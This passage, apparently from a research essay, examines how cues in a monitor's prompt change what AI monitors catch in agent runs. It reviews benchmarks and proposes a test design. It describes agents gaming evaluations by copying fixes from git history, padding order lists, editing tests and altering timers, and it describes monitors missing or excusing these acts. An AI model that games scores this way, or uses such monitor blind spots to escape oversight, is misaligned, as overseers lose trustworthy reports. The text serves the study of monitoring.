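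None of the prompts named a third trick, in which the agent adds extra orders to the list. Suppose the agent has finished two of its four required orders, for a score of 50%. If it adds two easy orders that nobody asked for and completes them, its score rises to 67%, even though it has made no progress on the task.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged all ten scripted runs with a named trick, none of the ten honest runs, and none of the five runs with added orders. In 16 of its 20 judgements on those last five, it described the extra work correctly but classed the run as an unfinished task. This is the same kind of failure as calling the `git log` step routine, because the monitor detected the action but not what was wrong with it.

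One of the prompts said that only the two named tricks counted as manipulation, so Gemini was following instructions when it did not flag the extra orders. The other prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without real progress, and gave the two tricks as examples. Gemini still missed the manipulation in all five runs under that prompt, and in all 25 runs of a repeat experiment. The broad definition was evidently not enough to make Gemini work out how the extra orders raised the score.

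These results do not show that naming the two tricks caused the misses, because every prompt named them. Gemini might have excused the extra orders with a neutral prompt too. The agent had also processed those orders correctly, which some people would call harmless extra work.

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged all 25 runs in the repeat and none of 25 honest runs that looked similar. But its explanations were wrong. Those for the first five runs, for example, described the agent as removing required orders or completing orders without checking them, the two tricks in the prompt. The model seems to have detected something unusual and then labeled it as one of the faults in its prompt. A person who read the explanation, checked the list and found no order missing might well dismiss the alert.

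Kezendirane also tested both prompts on 60 unscripted runs, which included 14 attempts at a named trick and 35 honest failures. With the prompt that allowed only the two tricks, the 8B model caught 13 attempts but also flagged 20 honest failures. With the broader definition, it caught four attempts and flagged no honest failures. The area under the ROC curve was 0.70 with the first prompt and 0.64 with the second, a difference that could easily be chance with so few attempts. The wording therefore mostly changed how readily the model flagged a run. A simple program with one rule for each trick caught all 14 attempts and flagged one honest failure. When people can describe a fault this exactly, a fixed rule may do better than a model with the description in its prompt.

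Training a monitor on one kind of fault is a more lasting way to tell it what to look for. Yang and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, to recognise insecure code, then tested it on other kinds of misbehaviour.

| Misbehaviour | Missed before training | Missed after training on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 15% | 0.3% |
| Harmful answers to questions | 17% | 34% |
| Answers swayed by a misleading hint | 60% | 71% |
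| Reasoning swayed by a misleading hint | 53% | 75% |
| Exploiting loopholes in coding tasks | 43% | 90% |
| Exploiting loopholes in other tasks | 37% | 56% |

The model became almost perfect at detecting the fault it was trained on and worse at detecting the other five. The rise in misses could reflect narrower detection or a higher threshold for flagging anything that doesn't look like insecure code, and we can't tell which from miss rates alone. Training on answers swayed by misleading hints instead reduced misses on all six kinds of fault, perhaps because that model flagged more of everything.

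### Naming categories of weakness in code

Code reviewers can draw their cues from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses such as using memory after releasing it. *iCodeReviewer* (Peng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of using the CWE. The test set came from a company's own code reviews and had 345 programs with a security issue and 337 without. The harmless programs were hard cases because each had previously set off an alarm that developers judged false.

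In their simplest prompt, Peng and colleagues asked for every possible weakness. In another, they listed the categories of concern and asked whether any were present. They also built a system that first analyses the code, then selects only the categories that could apply. For instance, it includes memory leaks only if the program allocates memory.

For each selected category, the system then follows a procedure written by senior developers. To check for a memory leak, the model works out what the surrounding functions do, traces every path from the point where the program reserves memory to the end of the function, and decides whether any path fails to release it. In one version, Peng and colleagues replaced these procedures with a single question about whether the issue was present.

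| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, any weakness | 73.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, list of all categories | 62.5% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek R1, any weakness | 67.2% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek R1, list of all categories | 54.8% | 43.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, one question per selected category | 75.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, a procedure per selected category | 75.5% | 62.7% |

Recall here is stricter than a plain hit rate because the reviewer has to identify the right category. Listing all the categories made both models worse. Under the channel model, one reason the list shouldn't have helped is that naming every category rules out very little. The list may also have prompted the models to report categories just because they were on it. In one example, Qwen 2.5 reported that an attacker could inject system commands into a program that never ran any.

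With the list, a reviewer can find fewer issues but explain them better. When engineers rated the comments, the share that described the issue accurately rose from 22% to 33% for Qwen 2.5 and from 13% to 22% for DeepSeek R1 when the models had the list.

The last two rows are the most informative. Asking directly about each relevant category gave about the same recall as asking for any weakness. Adding a procedure for checking raised recall by 19 points and left precision unchanged, so for these issues the procedure helped more than naming the fault. This result may overstate the benefit of procedures, because the company's own developers designed the system around issues in its own code. *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) offers some support from other code. Plain-language instructions did better on average than a basic prompt or a general request to reason step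 by step, although the best prompt depended on the weakness and the model.

Peng and colleagues report precision but not the false-alarm rate, which is how often each prompt led the model to flag harmless programs. The test also leaves out faults that the prompts don't cover, since all the issues belong to the system's five broad groups. By design, the prompts cover only weaknesses for which the system has a procedure.

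Checking code for more categories of fault finds more faults, but a larger share of the reports are false alarms. In Wu, Xu and colleagues' *MulVul* (2026), one model predicts which of ten broad categories a piece of code might belong to, and specialised models check the most likely ones. Checking five categories instead of one raised average recall from 29% to 48% and cut average precision from 40% to 27%. Most of the extra recall came from the second category. Running a monitor several times with a different cue each time involves the same tradeoff.

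Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the prompts repeatedly and kept the versions that scored best. The final prompt for choosing categories included an instruction not to infer vulnerabilities beyond the listed patterns. This rule reduces false alarms without lowering detection on a test where every fault belongs to a known category. In real code, a model that followed it would ignore any new kind of fault. Optimising a prompt on known faults can therefore unintentionally produce an exclusive cue.

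Even a very strong cue leaves many faults undetected. In *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of the weakness category, marked the relevant lines and supplied the surrounding code. They tested 2,000 pairs of programs, each made up of a vulnerable program and its patched version. Both versions came with the same kind of cue, so the cue did not reveal which version was vulnerable. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 67% accuracy, and models wrongly reported the original flaw in about 10% of patched programs. If both figures apply to DeepSeek-R1, it correctly identified only about 44% of the flaws.

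Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a model understood one particular flaw, so they had no reason to measure unnamed faults. Under their more lenient scoring, a model still got credit for a correct rejection if it reported a different flaw in patched code. That is fair when the other flaw may be real, but it hides false alarms that a programmer would have to investigate.

Human reviewers rarely raise security unless prompted. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which only about 1% of code review comments were about security. We can't tell from that figure how many flaws the reviewers missed, since much of the code may have had none.

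### Judging runs in groups

An operator who can't name the fault can give the monitor something to compare the run with. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested this on reward hacking, or gaming the scoring instead of doing the task. Their dataset, TRACE, has 268 runs with reward hacking and 249 clean ones. An AI agent wrote the runs and software engineers checked them. Models judged the runs one at a time or in groups of five or ten.

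The best model, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% on single runs and 63% on runs in groups. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro F1 averages the F1 for hacked runs with the F1 for clean runs. Deshpande and colleagues call this score a detection rate, but it doesn't measure the share of hacks the model caught. On this dataset, flipping a coin would score about 50% and calling every run clean would score about 33%, so 45% suggests the model called most runs clean.

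Claude Opus 4.5, an extreme case, raised no false alarms on single runs but missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it judged runs in groups of ten. A lower threshold for flagging could produce a rise that large even if the model got no better at telling hacked runs from clean ones. A monitor with a d' of 2 that flags one clean run in a thousand would score 46% on TRACE. The same monitor would score 84% if its threshold were halfway between the bell curves for clean and hacked runs.

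There is reason to expect a lower threshold for flagging a run in a group, because the printed prompt asks the model to compare runs and identify "outliers exhibiting reward hacking", which implies that some are present. With only one run, there is nothing to compare. Hit and false-alarm rates for each group size would show whether comparison also improved discrimination. Deshpande and colleagues found that models named the right kind of hack more often when a larger share of the group was clean, which suggests that clean runs are a useful reference. However, each run had its own invented scenario, and several attempts at the same task might be easier to compare.

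The TRACE prompt also contained cues. It gave four examples of reward hacking, including changing tests and hardcoding outputs for particular test inputs. Models were good at identifying these kinds of hack but poor at identifying others, such as padding code with comments to make it look better or copying a solution from the web. Deshpande and colleagues attribute the difference to how much understanding of intent each kind requires. The difference may also arise because the prompt described the easier kinds more directly. Removing the examples, or replacing them with examples of the harder kinds, would help distinguish between these explanations.

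Models often excused a hack because the user in the run had accepted the result. They also tended to treat some hacks as merely poor engineering, even when Deshpande and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more direct prompt.

### Finding unusual actions for a person to judge

Zhong and colleagues' tool, Hodoscope, also compares runs but relies on a person to judge them. It needs at least two groups of runs, such as runs by different models on the same tasks. It splits each run into single actions, and a language model summarises what each action did and why in two short lines, without file or project names. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the tool uses these lists to place the actions on a flat map, with similar ones close together.

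The tool then estimates how densely each group's actions cover every part of the map. For a group g and a point p, it calculates:

difference = density of g at p − average density of the other groups at p

Areas with a large positive difference contain actions that are unusually common in that group. The tool shows these areas in red, and a reviewer can click on a point to read the original action. It can also produce a reading list that favours actions from these areas but spreads out the choices to avoid repetition.

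Zhong and colleagues found the open git history in Commit0 this way. It had inflated the scores of at least five models. To measure the effort saved, they counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of cheating. The table gives averages over ten repeats.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
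| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full method reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where 1.1% of actions were clear cases. On the other two, starting with whatever the group did most often was enough. Weaker, cheaper models for the summaries and the map worked about as well.

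These counts are for a reviewer who is already looking at the right group and recognises cheating on sight. On Commit0 there were 15 models, and a reviewer who didn't know which one had cheated would have to read part of the list for several of them. A reviewer may also find a single `git log` command as routine as Opus 4.6 did, although a cluster of them from one model is more suspicious.

The method works poorly when every group cheats in the same way, because the groups then differ little. It can also miss cheating that happens in only one or two runs, which may be too rare to form a visible cluster. Many unusual actions are harmless, such as a model's tendency to debug in a particular way. Zhong and colleagues chose not to measure a false-alarm rate because the tool does not give verdicts, but an operator still has to pay people to read the harmless actions.

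## How much current tests tell the monitor

Most published scores for AI monitors come from tests whose prompts contain a cue. The cue may be a full description of the fault or only a general category. The prompts show which kind was used, but the score alone doesn't.

Several of these tests concern chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes before answering. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) told the monitor exactly which influence to look for. Guan and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did the same in parts of *Monitoring Monitorability*, a larger set of tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave monitors a category of misbehaviour with a list of examples and tested them on MALT, its collection of agent runs. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) also named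 a category in *RH-Detect*, but gave briefer examples. Yang and colleagues gave the weakest cue in the main prompt of AutoMonitor-Bench, where they asked only for a safety audit.

| Test | Cue in the monitor's prompt | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit influence, Duzan and Cooper Stickland | The exact detail that may have changed the answer | Hit rate | 16% to 93%, depending on the task |
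| *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues | An exact hint, known solution steps or a kind of misbehaviour | Hit rate × correct-rejection rate | About 0.7 to 0.8 overall |
| MALT, METR | Cheating, with five examples | Hit rate at 5% false alarms | 87% for the best monitor |
| RH-Detect, Quan and colleagues | Reward hacking, with six brief examples | Misses and false alarms | 10% to 11% and 2% to 4% for the two best models |
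| AutoMonitor-Bench, Yang and colleagues | A request for a safety and integrity audit | Misses and false alarms | 15% to 36% and 32% to 41% for four models |

The test with the strongest cue has the lowest hit rate in the table, so the tests differ in more than their cues.

### When the prompt names the influence

Duzan and Cooper Stickland wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. In one of their examples, a user asks whether to choose Gmail or Proton Mail and mentions in passing that Gmail lobbies against open-source projects. If the model usually recommends Gmail but now recommends Proton Mail, the remark probably changed its answer. In a second version, the user asks for Proton Mail because of the lobbying and tells the model not to mention the lobbying in its reasoning or its reply.

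The monitor, GPT-5, received a description of the remark along with the model's reasoning. It had to decide whether the remark or the user's request had led to the recommendation. Seven models took this test and three others. In one, they rated essays, poems, job candidates or the urgency of medical cases. In another, they answered hard exam questions after seeing worked examples whose correct answers were all in the same position. In the last, they wrote programs and chose which software library (a package of ready-made code) to use.

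The false-alarm rates in this table are for cases where the detail was present but the answer did not change.

| Task | Passing remark or pattern: hits, false alarms | Direct instruction: hits, false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two options | 16%, 3% | 62%, 39% |
| Giving a rating | 57%, 28% | 68%, 47% |
| Answering exam questions | 19%, 9% | 60%, 25% |
| Choosing a software library | 93%, 22% | 94%, too few cases |

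When a passing remark changed the choice between two options, the monitor noticed the influence only 16% of the time, even though its prompt named the remark. Two checks suggest that in most of the missed cases, the reasoning contained no evidence of the influence. Duzan and Cooper Stickland ran five versions of the monitor, using three models and several prompts, and at least one of the five noticed the influence in only 27% of cases. They also had a person read 120 changed answers from all four tasks without seeing the monitor's verdicts. The person saw an influence in four of the 80 answers that the monitor had missed.

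The person agreed less often with the monitor's detections and saw an influence in 30 of 40. In most of the disagreements, the reasoning discussed the detail and then dismissed it. The table may therefore count too many hits.

Some of the misses may not be real misses either, because models sometimes change their answers by chance. The test did not rule this out, since it included any model that had picked the same option in at least four of five runs without the remark. Suppose models would switch 10% of the time without the remark and 40% of the time with it. A quarter of the switches would then have nothing to do with the remark, and a perfect monitor would not flag them. Allowing for this would raise the hit rate only from 16% to about 21%. For the three Claude models, the monitor also worked from a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out a mention of the remark.

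How passing remarks compare with direct instructions depends on which clean cases are used to measure false alarms. In the two-option task, the direct instruction raised both hits and false alarms, giving a d' of 0.60, compared with 0.91 for the passing remark. Duzan and Cooper Stickland explain that a model can mention an instruction in its reasoning and then decline to follow it, which their monitor counts as influence.

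In a second check, the monitor read reasoning from cases with no remark, while its prompt falsely stated that there had been one. It reported an influence in 0.6% of those cases. With that false-alarm rate, d' is about 2.8 for the direct instruction and 1.5 for the passing remark, so the order reverses. The false cue did not make the monitor report influence indiscriminately. However, the check is easy to pass, because a model's reasoning is unlikely to cite a remark the model never read.

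The amount of evidence in the reasoning depends on the task and on the agent's own instructions. In one variation, the model could connect an option to the misconduct in the remark only by tracing a long chain of company ownership. This raised the hit rate from 12% to 51% on the remarks that could take this form, because the models wrote out the chain as they traced it. In another variation, an ordinary instruction to focus on price, timing, convenience and features cut the hit rate from 16% to 5%, although the models switched almost as often. A developer might add such an instruction to reduce bias but hide it instead.

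A test with such a strong cue is a good way to find out whether the text contains evidence of the influence. If a monitor misses an influence that its prompt describes, and people reading the same text miss it too, a monitor without the description will almost certainly miss it. A high hit rate is weaker evidence of how well a monitor would do in deployment. In the library task, the monitor noticed 93% of the influences, but an operator would not know to ask about a remark on a library's maintainers. A monitor looking for anything suspicious might consider the same reasoning ordinary, as Opus 4.6 did with the `git log` command. Every prompt that Duzan and Cooper Stickland tried named the detail, so their results include no uncued hit rate for comparison.

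### OpenAI's monitorability score

*Monitoring Monitorability* uses three kinds of test, with cues of different strengths. In the intervention tests, researchers add something to a question, such as a hint that a professor favours a particular answer, and the monitor decides whether the model used it. The cue describes the exact influence. Duzan and Cooper Stickland borrowed this design. In the process tests, a model solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor looks for the steps of one of them. This cue is just as specific, although nothing is wrong with the reasoning. In the outcome tests, the monitor looks for a kind of behaviour, such as cheating on a coding task, so the cue names only a category. An average over all three is therefore a poor measure of how well a monitor does with any one strength of cue.

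The score multiplies two rates:

score = hit rate × correct-rejection rate

The correct-rejection rate is the share of clean cases that the monitor leaves unflagged. When there are two kinds of clean case, the score uses the square root of the product of their rates. For the direct instruction in the two-option task, the monitor correctly rejected 61.3% of cases where the instruction did not change the answer and 99.4% of cases without a remark. The score is therefore 0.623 × √(0.613 × 0.994), or 0.49. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags cases at random can't average more than 0.25.

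Multiplying the rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by flagging everything, but it doesn't fully separate discrimination from the threshold. The invented monitor from the section on signal detection theory scores 0.45 without a cue and 0.54 with Cue A, which only lowers its threshold. Cue B, which improves discrimination, raises the score to 0.72. So a higher score after a prompt change could come from a lower threshold or from better discrimination.

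Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* that the hint causes only some of the answers that match it, so the hit rate in the intervention tests needs an adjustment. Suppose a model picks an answer 20% of the time without a hint and 50% with one. The hint must account for at least 30 of every 50 answers that match it, but nobody can tell which 30. A monitor that flags at least 60% of the matching answers therefore gets a full score. If a weak hint raised the share only from 20% to 21%, flagging just 5% would be enough, so the test leaves out questions where the hint has little effect.

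Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three open models to write shorter reasoning, then used the score to test whether a monitor could still tell when a user's views or a biasing remark had changed an answer. The score mostly held up, although it fell for some models whose reasoning became very short. The score suits this comparison because the monitor was the same before and after training, so a fall suggests that training removed some of the evidence.

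Critics of the OpenAI tests object that excluding weak hints can leave very few questions, and that two models may be scored on different ones. They also point out that using a professor's hint is not misbehaviour. The intervention tests measure how openly a model describes what influenced it, and the process tests measure how fully it writes out its steps. Only the outcome tests measure whether a monitor can detect harmful actions.

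The answer key in an outcome test can be wrong. Some of these tests give the agent a coding task with a length limit that is meant to be impossible to meet, so any agent that passes is assumed to have cheated. The researchers set the limit by dividing the length of a known solution by a number between 5 and 15. One limit was 96 characters, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution in 93. The test would have counted a miss against a monitor that correctly classified this solution as honest.

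### Broader requests

In RH-Detect, six models judged 5,021 responses and agent runs from six earlier datasets. The prompt asked about "reward hacking or evaluation gaming" and gave brief examples, such as tampering with tests and exploiting tools. The best two models, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, flagged 3.5% and 2.2% of the clean items. Quan and colleagues don't report miss rates, but their accuracy figures and the share of items with reward hacking imply rates of about 10% and 11%. GPT-5 Nano, given the same prompt, flagged 35% of clean items and missed about 15% of the hacks, so the cue alone does not determine how readily a model flags an item.

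The averages combine sources with very different miss rates. On long agent runs from MALT and Deshpande and colleagues' TRACE dataset, the same calculation gives miss rates of about 30% for Qwen and 34% for Gemini. On the other four sources, both rates are about 6%. Quan and colleagues note that the sources also differ in length, format and type of hack, so the cause is unclear.

The test items themselves can also contain a cue. About two-fifths of them come from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset in which each request describes a measure that the model could exploit. For example, a request for a letter of recommendation might mention that the score depends partly on how many positive words the letter contains. The request indicates what cheating would look like before the monitor reaches the response. It does not reveal the verdict, because most of these requests appear once with an honest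 response and once with a hack. In ordinary use, an agent's instructions seldom describe the loophole.

The main prompt in AutoMonitor-Bench tells the monitor much less. The monitor has to "perform a safety and integrity audit" of a response and say whether it detected misbehaviour. In a second version, the monitor also has to quote its evidence and name a category. The table gives the results for four models, with d' calculated from the published rates.

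| Model | Verdict only: misses, false alarms | With quoted evidence: misses, false alarms | d', verdict only and with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36%, 32% | 25%, 50% | 0.83, 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17%, 41% | 13%, 53% | 1.18, 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15%, 36% | 7%, 58% | 1.39, 1.27 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30%, 39% | 20%, 36% | 0.80, 1.20 |

Asking for evidence made the first three models flag more of everything and discriminate slightly less well, despite instructions to be conservative and not to speculate. Only Qwen3-14B improved on both measures. Yang and colleagues also found that models with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54 across all 22 models tested). Differences in the models' thresholds for flagging would produce this pattern.

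These false-alarm rates are far higher than those of the best models on RH-Detect. The weaker cue may be one reason, but the models also differ, and AutoMonitor-Bench covers several kinds of misbehaviour besides reward hacking.

A general request also leaves the monitor to decide what counts as misbehaviour. The four models raised false alarms on 47% to 65% of honest responses in the tests of reward hacking, but on 14% to 25% in the tests of whether a misleading hint swayed the answer. Many requests in the reward-hacking tests tempt the monitored model to cheat, for example with a bonus for finishing today. A monitor may flag such an exchange because the request looks improper, even though the response resisted the temptation. A prompt that defined the misbehaviour might remove these false alarms without making the monitor more observant.

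### Finding errors in research papers

Two tests of AI reviewers may not establish that models can find errors when asked to but don't look for them in a normal review, although together they seem to show a large effect of cueing. FLAWS asks models to locate an error in a research paper. Dycke and Gurevych (2026) planted flaws in the reasoning of papers and collected ordinary AI reviews, and the flaws had no significant effect on those reviews.

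That may be true, but these two tests can't establish it, because they use different papers and different flaws. A wrong number in a results table may be much easier to find than a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results, whatever the prompt.

The scoring differs too. When a model is asked to locate an error, the task implies that there is one, so the model can succeed by pointing to the most doubtful passage without deciding whether it is bad enough to report. An ordinary reviewer has to make that decision and also comment on the paper's novelty, clarity and importance. If the reviewer mentions the planted flaw briefly but doesn't change its overall opinion, a measure of how much the review changed could miss the mention, while a measure of whether the reviewer located the error would count it as a success.

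"No significant effect" means that any difference between reviews of flawed and sound papers was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The hit rate could still be above zero. To measure the effect of the cue, researchers would have to give the same models the same flawed papers with both the cued and uncued requests, and score the answers the same way.

### Faults missing from the answer key

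Even a test with a neutral prompt can contain a hidden cue, because somebody had to find or plant the faults listed in its answer key. METR built MALT partly from runs in which agents misbehaved without being told to. Its staff found reward hacking by looking for odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and having models classify some of the runs. People reviewed each case before adding it to the dataset.

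If an agent cheated without producing an odd score, a suspicious word or a flag from a model, the run would probably not have reached those reviewers. The answer key would then not list the run as cheating, so a test on MALT would not count it as a miss if a monitor failed to flag it.

Such runs may be common, judging by METR's figures. The full dataset has 1,014 runs that people confirmed as benign and another 8,229 that METR presumes are benign, with an expected error rate of 6%. At that rate, about 490 of the presumed-benign runs would contain some kind of problem behaviour, compared with about 170 confirmed cases that arose without prompting. METR avoids counting these runs as clean by testing monitors only on the reviewed set, so the hit rate doesn't measure how many of the 490 a monitor would catch.

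Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. To measure how many cancers a screening test misses, they need a biopsy or another reliable check on people who test negative as well as those who test positive, but doctors are usually reluctant to biopsy someone who tested negative. Suppose 100 people screened have cancer, and the test detects 70 of them. Doctors biopsy everyone who tested positive but only one in ten of the others, so they find only 3 of the 30 missed cancers. The hit rate appears to be 70 out of 73, or 96%, when it is really 70%.

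For monitors, the bias depends on whether the search and the monitor tend to notice the same faults. If 100 runs contain cheating and the search finds 60 of them, a monitor that catches 54 of those 60 but only 10 of the other 40 has a measured hit rate of 90% and a true hit rate of 64%. If the test includes the other 40 as clean runs, the 10 that the monitor catches count as false alarms. In MALT, the search and the monitors probably notice some of the same faults, since models helped with the search and the monitors are models too.

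Random sampling partly solves the medical problem, but it works less well here. If doctors choose at random which people with negative results get a biopsy, researchers can multiply the 3 missed cancers by ten to get the correct figure. People could also review a random sample of the runs that no search picked out. But a biopsy can reveal a cancer that nobody suspected, while a reviewer has to recognise cheating to find it. A reviewer in 2024 who thought `git log` was harmless would have marked the run as clean, even if it had been chosen at random.

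The monitor's prompt can reflect the same knowledge as the search. METR's prompt for reward hacking lists changes to the scoring program, altered tests and other known kinds of cheating. On the reviewed runs, the best monitor, GPT-5, caught 87% of the reward hacking at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The prompt and the answer key might both omit a new kind of cheating, in which case the monitor's failure to catch it would not lower the 87%.

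A monitor can miss a fault even when its prompt mentions that kind of fault. In one MALT run, an agent that had to make a program faster instead altered the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. In the prompt, METR had warned the monitor, o4-mini, about changes to the scoring program, including replacing parts of it while it runs. The monitor still gave the run 0 out of 10 for cheating and stated that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

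A test's answer key can also count a useful alert as an error. METR wrote separate monitor prompts for reward hacking and for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. When it tested the monitors on runs with both problems, their scores fell, partly because monitors looking for one problem often flagged the other. The test counted these flags as false alarms, although most operators would want to see them. The flags are also modest evidence that a monitor can notice misbehaviour its prompt does not name. METR did not try a neutral prompt on the same runs, so it is unclear whether the monitors would have flagged more of them without a cue to look for the wrong problem.

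Duzan and Cooper Stickland's design avoids part of this problem. They compare a model's answers with and without a remark, so they can count an influence even if no reader of the reasoning would notice it. Most influences in the two-option task were of this kind. A dataset limited to influences that readers had found would have left them out, and the measured hit rate would have been much higher. But researchers can only plant influences they have thought of, so this design can't measure how often a monitor misses the others.

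## Designing a test that measures both the gain and the loss

To measure a cue's effect, testers need scores from more than one prompt. They could give a monitor the same runs several times with different prompts, and include faults that some of the prompts don't name. The design proposed below takes its parts from experiments on radiologists and AI models, but nobody appears to have run them all together.

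### The same runs under four prompts

In this example, the monitor reads runs by coding agents. Fault A is copying the official fix out of the git history, and fault B is editing a test so that broken code passes. Fault C, which no prompt mentions, is sending a password to an outside server. The monitor reads every run four times, each with a different prompt: a general request to report any problem, one naming A, one naming B, and one naming both. The test uses six kinds of run, with 200 of each. The table shows what testers can learn from each combination of prompt and kind of run.

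| Runs | General prompt | Names A | Names B | Lists both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Baseline for A | Gain from a valid cue | Loss from a misdirected cue | Gain when the cue covers two faults |
| B only | Baseline for B | Loss from a misdirected cue | Gain from a valid cue | Gain when the cue covers two faults |
| A and B | Second faults missed without a cue | B missed next to the named fault | A missed next to the named fault | Second faults missed despite the list |
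| C only | Baseline for C | Loss outside the cue | Loss outside the cue | Loss outside a longer cue |
| Clean, but resembles A | Baseline false alarms | False alarms suggested by the cue | General change in false alarms | False alarms suggested by the list |
| Clean and ordinary | Baseline false alarms | General change in false alarms | General change in false alarms | General change in false alarms |

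The prompt naming B makes B the cued fault and A the uncued one. If naming A reduces hits on B but naming B leaves hits on A unchanged, the harm depends on the particular faults, and a result for one cue may not hold for another.

The clean runs that resemble A include innocent uses of `git log`, so that a monitor can't appear better at finding A just by flagging every use of it. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, describes an experiment in which radiologists reread images with added information pointing to a particular lobe. They raised more false alarms inside that lobe and fewer outside it, but the false-alarm rate for whole images didn't change significantly. An overall false-alarm rate can therefore obscure a cue's effect on false alarms for the cued target.

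Testers can make the two-fault runs by adding A to copies of the runs that contain only B. B is then identical in both sets, so any difference in how often the monitor finds it must come from adding A. Wu and Wolfe use this comparison to define satisfaction of search.

Testers pair every run with every prompt, so the choice of prompt gives no evidence of whether a run is faulty. The question and answer options stay the same throughout. Testers should add neutral text to the general prompt to make it as long as the others, in case a longer prompt changes how the monitor uses its scoring scale. Two wordings of each prompt would show whether a result depends on the phrasing, which is why Shahriar and colleagues wrote two versions of each kind of context. One version of the prompt naming A could add "report any other problem too", since that is probably the first remedy an operator would try.

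Zhianpour and Janghorbani (2003) used part of this design in a radiology experiment, *Effect of Clinical Information on Brain CT Scan Interpretation*. They had three radiologists read 100 brain scans with no history, then with the true history, then with a false one. Of the 300 reports in each condition, they counted 180 as correct with no history, 267 with the true history and 108 with the false one. That would be a gain of 29 percentage points and a loss of 24.

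However, these counts contradict another of the study's results. In 180 of the 300 cases, the radiologist gave the same diagnosis all three times. At most 33 of those diagnoses could have been wrong, because only 33 reports were wrong with the true history. At least 147 reports should therefore have been correct with the false history, but the study reports 108. The study is useful as a model for the test's design, but not for estimating the size of the effects.

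Its fixed order also makes it hard to separate the effects of practice from those of the clinical history. *Impact of clinical history on chest radiograph interpretation* (2013), a study of pneumonia in children, has the same weakness. A language model can start every reading in a new conversation to avoid practice effects, but testers should still randomize the order of the prompts in case the company that runs the model changes it during the test.

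The pneumonia study is also a reason to report each monitor's results separately. When given the history, three of the six radiologists seemed more likely to report the main sign of pneumonia and two seemed less likely, and an average would have hidden both changes.

### Crediting only the right fault

If a prompt names fault A and the run contains only fault B, the monitor may flag the run for an A that isn't there. Counting any flag on a faulty run as a hit would understate the loss on B. For example, if the monitor finds B in 40% of these runs and wrongly reports A in 15% of the rest, the hit rate would appear to be 49%.

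The monitor should return a list of problems, each with the step where it happened, a short explanation and a score for the strength of the evidence. Shahriar and colleagues asked for a location and an explanation with each verdict so that they could check which flaw the model had found. They limited explanations to ten words, which they acknowledge may have constrained the models' reasoning, so a monitor should be allowed longer ones.

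Radiologists score lists like this with free-response ROC methods, which count marks instead of whole images. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of abnormalities outside the colon on colon scans, gives the two basic measures. The lesion localisation fraction is the share of all abnormalities that the reader marks in the right place. The non-lesion localisation fraction is the average number of false marks per case. This average has no upper limit because a reader can make any number of false marks on an image.

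Another version replaces the second measure with a false-positive rate between 0 and 1. A case counts as a false positive if the score of its highest-scoring false mark exceeds the threshold. The area under the curve measures how well a reader finds and locates abnormalities. For a monitor, testers can calculate the false-positive rate from clean runs only and count wrong reports in faulty runs separately. If a monitor names only one fault per run, the simpler localisation ROC is enough. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* uses it for images with at most one lesion and counts a hit only if the location is right.

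Testers have to decide how close a report must be to count as correct. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, people saw each mammogram briefly and tried to mark the cancer. When they saw dense breasts for a quarter of a second, they marked the right place 11% of the time under a strict rule and 20% under a rule that allowed a margin of error. The looser rule also made lucky guesses more likely to count, raising the chance rate to 9%.

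A strict scoring rule could require the monitor to identify the faulty step and correctly explain what is wrong there, while a looser one could accept a report that names the right kind of fault anywhere in the run. The prompt naming A also gives the monitor the words to describe A, so graders should credit a correct explanation however it is worded, and they should not see which prompt produced it.

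The share of faulty runs that the monitor flags, whether or not it finds the fault, is still worth reporting. Wu and Wolfe describe experiments in which radiologists saw a mammogram for as little as a quarter of a second. They could tell abnormal cases from normal ones better than chance, but did no better than chance at marking the location of the abnormality. A monitor might likewise flag a run as odd without finding the fault, which could still be useful if a person then checks the run. But an alert with a wrong explanation may lead that person to look in the wrong place.

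The test scores each fault separately when a run contains two. Suppose that, with a prompt naming fault A, the monitor finds fault B in 40% of runs where B appears alone, but in only 25% of copies of those runs that also contain A. This drop comes from the presence of A and adds to any harm the cue does by itself. If the drop is much smaller with a general prompt, naming A has made the monitor more likely to stop once it finds A.

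### Comparing prompts at the same false-alarm rate

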